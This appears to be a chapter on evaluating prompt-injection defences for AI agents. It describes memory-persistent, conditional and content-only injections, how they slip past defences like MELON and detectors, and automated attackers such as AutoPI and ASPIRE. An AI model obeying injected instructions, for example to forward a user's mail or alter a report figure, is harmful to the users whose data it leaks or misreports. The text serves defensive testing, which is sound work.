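6. Start a new session without the email, send some harmless test messages and watch what leaves the mailbox.
7. Give the assistant access to the mailbox again, and replace any passwords that the leaked mail contained.

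Finding every change depends on a log that the assistant can't edit. In Louck's system, each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so an entry altered later no longer matches its recorded fingerprint. The log can reveal tampering, but restoring the files also requires saved versions. *Always-On Agents* also lists rollback as a possible target for attack. For example, if the assistant could restore its own old files, an injection might get it to bring back the version with the stranger's rule, so only the administrator should be able to restore them.

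Memory is the hardest part to repair. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), a deleted entry can remain in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and stores that several agents share. Restoring a version from before the email removes the rule from the main memory, but also everything useful the assistant has learned since.

Deleting only the bad memories is difficult because they become entangled with good ones, as *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) explains. The tool in *MemAudit* (2026) looks for suspicious memories after harm occurs, but it can delete useful ones by mistake. If the software had labelled each memory with its source, the administrator could delete everything derived from the stranger's email and keep the rest. Without labels, it is safer to restore the old version and add back only the later notes that the user recognises.

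A successful test doesn't prove that the memory is clean, because a rule that applies only to the month-end financial report wouldn't affect test messages sent mid-month. The administrator therefore also has to read the remaining notes and any outside documents they link to, and keep checking outgoing mail until the assistant has handled its regular monthly jobs.

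## How can a defence be tested against goals it was not designed for?

Before restoring the office assistant's mailbox access, the administrator might compare defences by their published attack success rates. A low rate is good evidence about the goals the testers tried but can be poor evidence about others, since the defence may have stopped the tested attacks only because their goals were conspicuous.

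Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, make a related point about injection techniques with a formula that works equally well for goals. Let $R_g$ be the share of attacks with goal $g$ that a defence withstands, $G$ the set of goals an attacker might have, and $S$ the goals in the test. Then

$$\min_{g \in S} R_g \;\geq\; \min_{g \in G} R_g.$$

Even the worst result in the test therefore overstates the protection against an attacker who would accept any goal in $G$, unless the test includes the goal the defence blocks least often.

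Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, measured how large the difference can be. In their example, a user wants a public announcement written from planning notes for a workshop at 10 a.m. An instruction hidden in the notes could tell the assistant to print a single word instead, or to write the announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. The second kind of goal, which the researchers call "near-target", still looks like the job the user requested.

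A language model proposed near-target goals for existing test tasks, along with an injected instruction for each, and the whole set was finalized before seven models were tested on it. Each task allowed three attempts. On language tasks, the usual fixed goals succeeded 3.2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injection. Near-target goals that made the answer wrong succeeded 36.7% of the time, and those that made it harmful succeeded 18.4% of the time. All seven models did worse against the near-target goals than against the fixed ones.

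Each goal had its own injected text, so the difference in wording may explain part of the rise. A wrong starting time is also much less harmful than a stolen mailbox. But the attacker needed no extra attempts and did not adapt to any model.

### Nine ways in which injections differ

Chang and colleagues provide terms for describing what a test covers. They classify injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. They include a dimension only if switching between its categories changes what a defence must observe, where it must act or what it must assume.

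| Dimension | Usual category | Less common category |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system distrusts it | The system trusts it |
| Fragmentation | All in one text | Split across several texts |
| Visibility | The user can see it | Hidden from the user |
| Readability | Plain once exposed | Needs decoding or translation |
| Condition | Acts unconditionally | Acts only if something else happens |
| Agent state | No lasting change | A lasting change to the agent |
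| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
| Effect | Adds or changes actions | Changes only their content |
| User's task | Left undone or wrong | Completed correctly |

Three of these matter most for the stranger's email. The first is a **change to agent state**. An agent can later treat a stored rule as trusted guidance, so a test that stops after the first session checks the defence only while the source still counts as untrusted.

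An injection that acts only under a certain condition can defeat defences that test the agent's behaviour, such as MELON, which reruns the agent with a harmless request. For example, an injection that acts only when the user asks to pay an invoice does nothing in a rerun without such a request. A tester who never meets the condition can also wrongly count the attack as a failure.

An attack's **effect** determines whether a list of tool calls can reveal it. An injected payment appears as an extra call, but a changed payee appears only in the arguments of a call the user wanted. A changed payee is a change of content, as is a false figure in the final answer. If the attacker leaves the rest of the user's task intact, checking that the task is complete won't reveal such a change either.

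Testers still need a list of goals alongside the nine dimensions. An instruction to run a command and an instruction to email a file to an outsider can have the same nine labels, since both add an action that the user didn't request. A test set could therefore cover every category in the table without including any attempt to steal mail.

### What nine benchmarks leave out

Chang and colleagues applied their labels to nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and the test set from *Hidden in Memory*. Most of the benchmarks consisted mainly of attacks that were visible, plainly worded and unconditional, appeared in a single text, and made no lasting change to the agent. Conditional attacks and attacks on agent state came mostly from benchmarks built to study them.

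A large collection of attacks can cover few attacker goals. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 different attacks from a public contest to attack an email assistant, but the contest had only four scenarios, and these fixed the attacker's goal.

With two categories in each of nine dimensions, there are $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations, too many to test thoroughly. The researchers therefore looked at pairs of categories. There are

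$$\binom{9}{2} \times 2^2 = 36 \times 4 = 144$$

such pairs, and 19 of them (13%) appeared in none of the nine benchmarks. Of the 36 pairs that combine two of the less common categories, 15 (42%) were missing.

In these figures, a pair counts as covered if a single case in any of the nine benchmarks includes it, so a developer who tests on only one benchmark will usually miss more pairs. Covering every pair also doesn't guarantee that larger combinations are covered. For example, a stored rule that waits for the month-end report and then changes one figure combines a change to agent state, a condition and a change of content. The benchmarks could include each pair of these without any case containing all three.

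Some gaps are easy to fill, for example by encoding an existing attack without changing anything else. But conditional attacks, split attacks and changes to agent state usually require new test cases or a new test environment, such as one where the agent keeps its memory between sessions.

### Forty cases, before and after a change

To test whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting with one randomly chosen attack. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then rewrote each case so that the attack was conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at content. An automatic check accepted 35 cases on the first try and the other five within three.

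The researchers ran both sets on GPT-5.6 Luna, first with no added defence and then with each of four defences. They also tested Meta SecAlign, a separate model. No attack in the original set succeeded in any of these setups, but the altered set gave different results.

| Configuration | Successful attacks, original cases | Successful attacks, altered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no added defence | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
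| With CaMeL | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| With MELON | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| With a DeBERTa detector | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| With PromptArmor, a detector that removes injections | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Meta SecAlign | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

The two detectors, PromptArmor and DeBERTa, stopped the same number of attacks, but on the altered cases the agent completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with DeBERTa. With CaMeL, it completed 27.5%, and some attacks may have failed simply because the agent didn't get far enough into the task.

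MELON's result differs from the undefended agent's by one case, which is no evidence that MELON makes an agent less safe. The result does fit the weakness described above. The generator took each condition from the user's request, so the condition held in the real run but probably not in MELON's rerun. An attack that changes only content also adds no suspicious tool call for MELON to detect.

The researchers chose Luna partly for its perfect score on the original set, so the zeros there are less surprising. They later repeated the test with two other models. Without a defence, the attack success rate rose from 5% to 25% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 45% on GPT-4o mini, so the increase doesn't depend on the choice of Luna.

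The alterations could change the user's task, the attacker's objective and the test for success at once. In one example, the original attack emails all of the user's cloud files to an outsider. The content-only version instead adds a sentence to the assistant's answer that gives the outsider's address as the contact for help with cloud files. This would do less immediate harm than the theft. Chang and colleagues ran each case once and call the comparison descriptive rather than causal.

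None of the altered cases involved self-modification, because the researchers chose properties that AgentDojo could already express without giving the agent a lasting memory. CaMeL's single failure in 40 is therefore no evidence of how it would handle a rule that the stranger's email had planted a week earlier.

### What zero successes can show

Even for the kind of attack tested, 40 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. If each attack independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all 40 fail is $(1-p)^{40}$. At the usual 95% confidence level, the largest $p$ compatible with zero successes is therefore

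$$1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%.$$

By the same standard, the one successful attack against CaMeL is compatible with a success rate of up to about 11%. A tester would need 299 cases with no successful attacks to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

The upper limit on the true attack success rate is higher for individual goals. If a tester divided 42 cases equally among six goals and no attack succeeded, each goal would have only seven cases, and its true rate could be as high as 35%. Testers can show this uncertainty by giving a range beside each result, as *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, does for its defence results.

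Testing more cases gives better evidence only about attacks of the same kind. If Chang and colleagues had run another thousand cases like the originals and all had failed, the upper limit on the success rate for those attacks would have fallen to about 0.3%, but the altered attacks would have succeeded just as often. The 6,000 emails that failed to extract one secret have the same limitation.

### Who wrote the text, and what does it ask for?

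A tester who adds new goals also has to decide where to put the injected text. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *METAPI* that the position and the goal have to be chosen together, because the same outcome can be an attack or legitimate use, depending on who wrote the instruction.

They distinguish bystanders, whose text the agent happens to come across, from participants, whose information the task requires. A stranger whose message turns up in an inbox search is a bystander and has no legitimate say in the task, so any attempt to redirect the agent is an attack. A job applicant is a participant and may describe their own qualifications in a résumé, even falsely, but may not instruct the agent to hire them or claim that the personnel department has approved the hire. The test is whether the text's author could have achieved the same outcome by changing something under their own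 control.

This rule excludes some cases that other researchers count, such as the $500 invoice with hidden text that makes the assistant report $50. Under the rule, the hidden text would be an attack if an outsider planted it, but ordinary data manipulation if the supplier did, because the supplier could have billed $50 instead. A test of false answers therefore needs to specify who controls the text, or two testers could score the same defence differently for the same behaviour.

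MetaPI is a tool that turns ordinary tests of agents' usefulness into injection tests. It records how an agent completes a task, finds text that an outsider could have written, proposes suitable attacker goals and then revises the injected text for up to 12 rounds. It produced 183 attacks from 150 tasks in three benchmarks, for $0.32 to $0.39 each. Developers keep updating the underlying benchmarks, so testers can keep producing attacks for new kinds of work.

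Its goals either redirect an action the agent would take anyway or add a new one. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, redirecting succeeded more often than adding, which fits what Wei and colleagues found. The position of the injected text alone made no consistent difference.

None of the eight defences combined strong security with strong usefulness. Without a defence, between 44% and 50% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the benchmark. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, halved the rate on AppWorld to 25% with little loss of usefulness. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, but the agents also completed none of the tasks. Because an agent that does nothing will pass any injection test, security scores should be reported together with usefulness scores.

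### How hard did the attacker try?

Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting the number of attempts behind every attack success rate. On AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the agent's model, the benchmark's own attack text succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios on the first attempt. The rate rose to 67.0% when AutoPI, their automated attacker, could revise that text for up to 529 attempts per scenario.

AutoPI could instead use the same 529 attempts to work through a list of 34 techniques for constructing an injection. This strategy succeeded in only 42.9% of scenarios, but it produced successful injections with 31 of the techniques, compared with 20 for the first strategy. Choosing by success rate alone would favour the first strategy, which reveals fewer ways to attack the agent.

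AutoPI varies only the attack technique. The benchmark sets the goal for each scenario, so covering many techniques doesn't mean covering many goals.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker search for goals too. Its system examines what an agent's tools can do, proposes harmful consequences and tests them, then uses the results to choose what to try next. It counts each distinct combination of consequence, technique and location as one weakness. A version that concentrated on promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 weaknesses, while one that kept looking for new attacks succeeded in 40.0% and found 81.

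The full ASPIRE tool succeeded in 52.4% of its tests in AgentDojo's environments, while three other attackers, including two that revised text for fixed tasks, stayed below 1%. The comparison favours ASPIRE because it also wrote the user's request and could choose goals that suited the agent. This makes it useful for finding neglected goals, but its success rate is a poor estimate of how often a malicious email from a stranger would work.

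A stated attack budget should include the number of attempts, whether the attacker knows the user's request, what the attacker sees after a failure and whether the attacker may switch goals. Goal switching matters because 200 attempts at one goal test a defence differently from 200 attempts spread over six.

### A test grid for the office assistant

For the office assistant, the administrator could start with six attacker goals and check where a defence could detect each one. The grid below does this for two defences. The command filter examines only shell commands. The information-flow control requires a trusted source for commands, outgoing mail and changes to settings.

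| Injected goal | Where a defence could see it | Check a later session? | Command filter | Information-flow control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a command | The command and the program it starts | Only if the command leaves something behind | Stops commands that match its rules | Stops commands that untrusted text caused |
| Leak data once | The outgoing message, web request or displayed answer | No | Misses it | Stops data going to people who may not read it, if it covers that route |
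| Leak data repeatedly | The creation of the rule or schedule, then each leak | Yes | Misses it | Can stop the rule's creation, but not forwarding by the mail server afterwards |
| Change memory | The write, then the loading of the note | Yes | Misses it | Stops it only if it checks memory writes or keeps labels in storage |
| Change permissions | The write to the settings | Yes, after a restart | Misses it, and may lose its own rules | Stops it if it checks every route to the settings |
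| Falsify an answer | The answer, compared with its source | Only if a stored rule could cause it | Misses it | Marks the answer as untrusted, but can't tell that it is false |

These entries are predictions based on how the two defences work. To test them, the administrator needs a separate set of cases for each goal. If no attack succeeded in 59 cases, the upper limit on the success rate for that goal would be about 5%, so testing six goals would take 354 cases. Each task also needs a run without an injection, which Gong and colleagues use to exclude errors that the model makes anyway.

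To test whether a leak repeats in later sessions, the tester delivers the stranger's email, ends the session, deletes the email and sends the mailbox something new. The tester then checks both the assistant's own log and what left the mail server. To test whether a permission change persists, the tester restarts the software and tries a harmless command that it should refuse.

MemHarmBench, by Wang and colleagues, is a useful model for memory tests. In its second session, the agent receives new business records and an ordinary request that neither contains the attacker's preferred value nor asks the agent to recall the stored rule. If the agent still chooses that value, the stored rule is the likely cause. Testing a conditional rule also requires a request that meets its condition, such as one for the month-end report.

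Testing a defence against goals it wasn't designed for requires its developers to finish it before they learn all of the goals in the test. The test by Zhao and colleagues didn't meet this condition, because they had added rules to suit its five goals. The administrator could tell the developers about three of the six goals, let them set their rules, and then test all six. A large difference in results between the disclosed and undisclosed goals would suggest that the rules depend on knowing the goal in advance, though both groups should include easy and hard goals. Chang and colleagues also ask developers to list the kinds of attack they left out, so that nobody assumes an untested row is safe.

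The administrator needs to run the grid again when the assistant gets a new model or tool, and replaying old attacks isn't enough. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, point out that when an old attack fails, the weakness may be gone or the attack may no longer fit the agent. They record why each attack worked and what condition made it possible. The forwarding rule, for example, might depend on the assistant being able to change mailbox settings without approval. The administrator can check this directly after an update, even if the stranger's original email no longer works.
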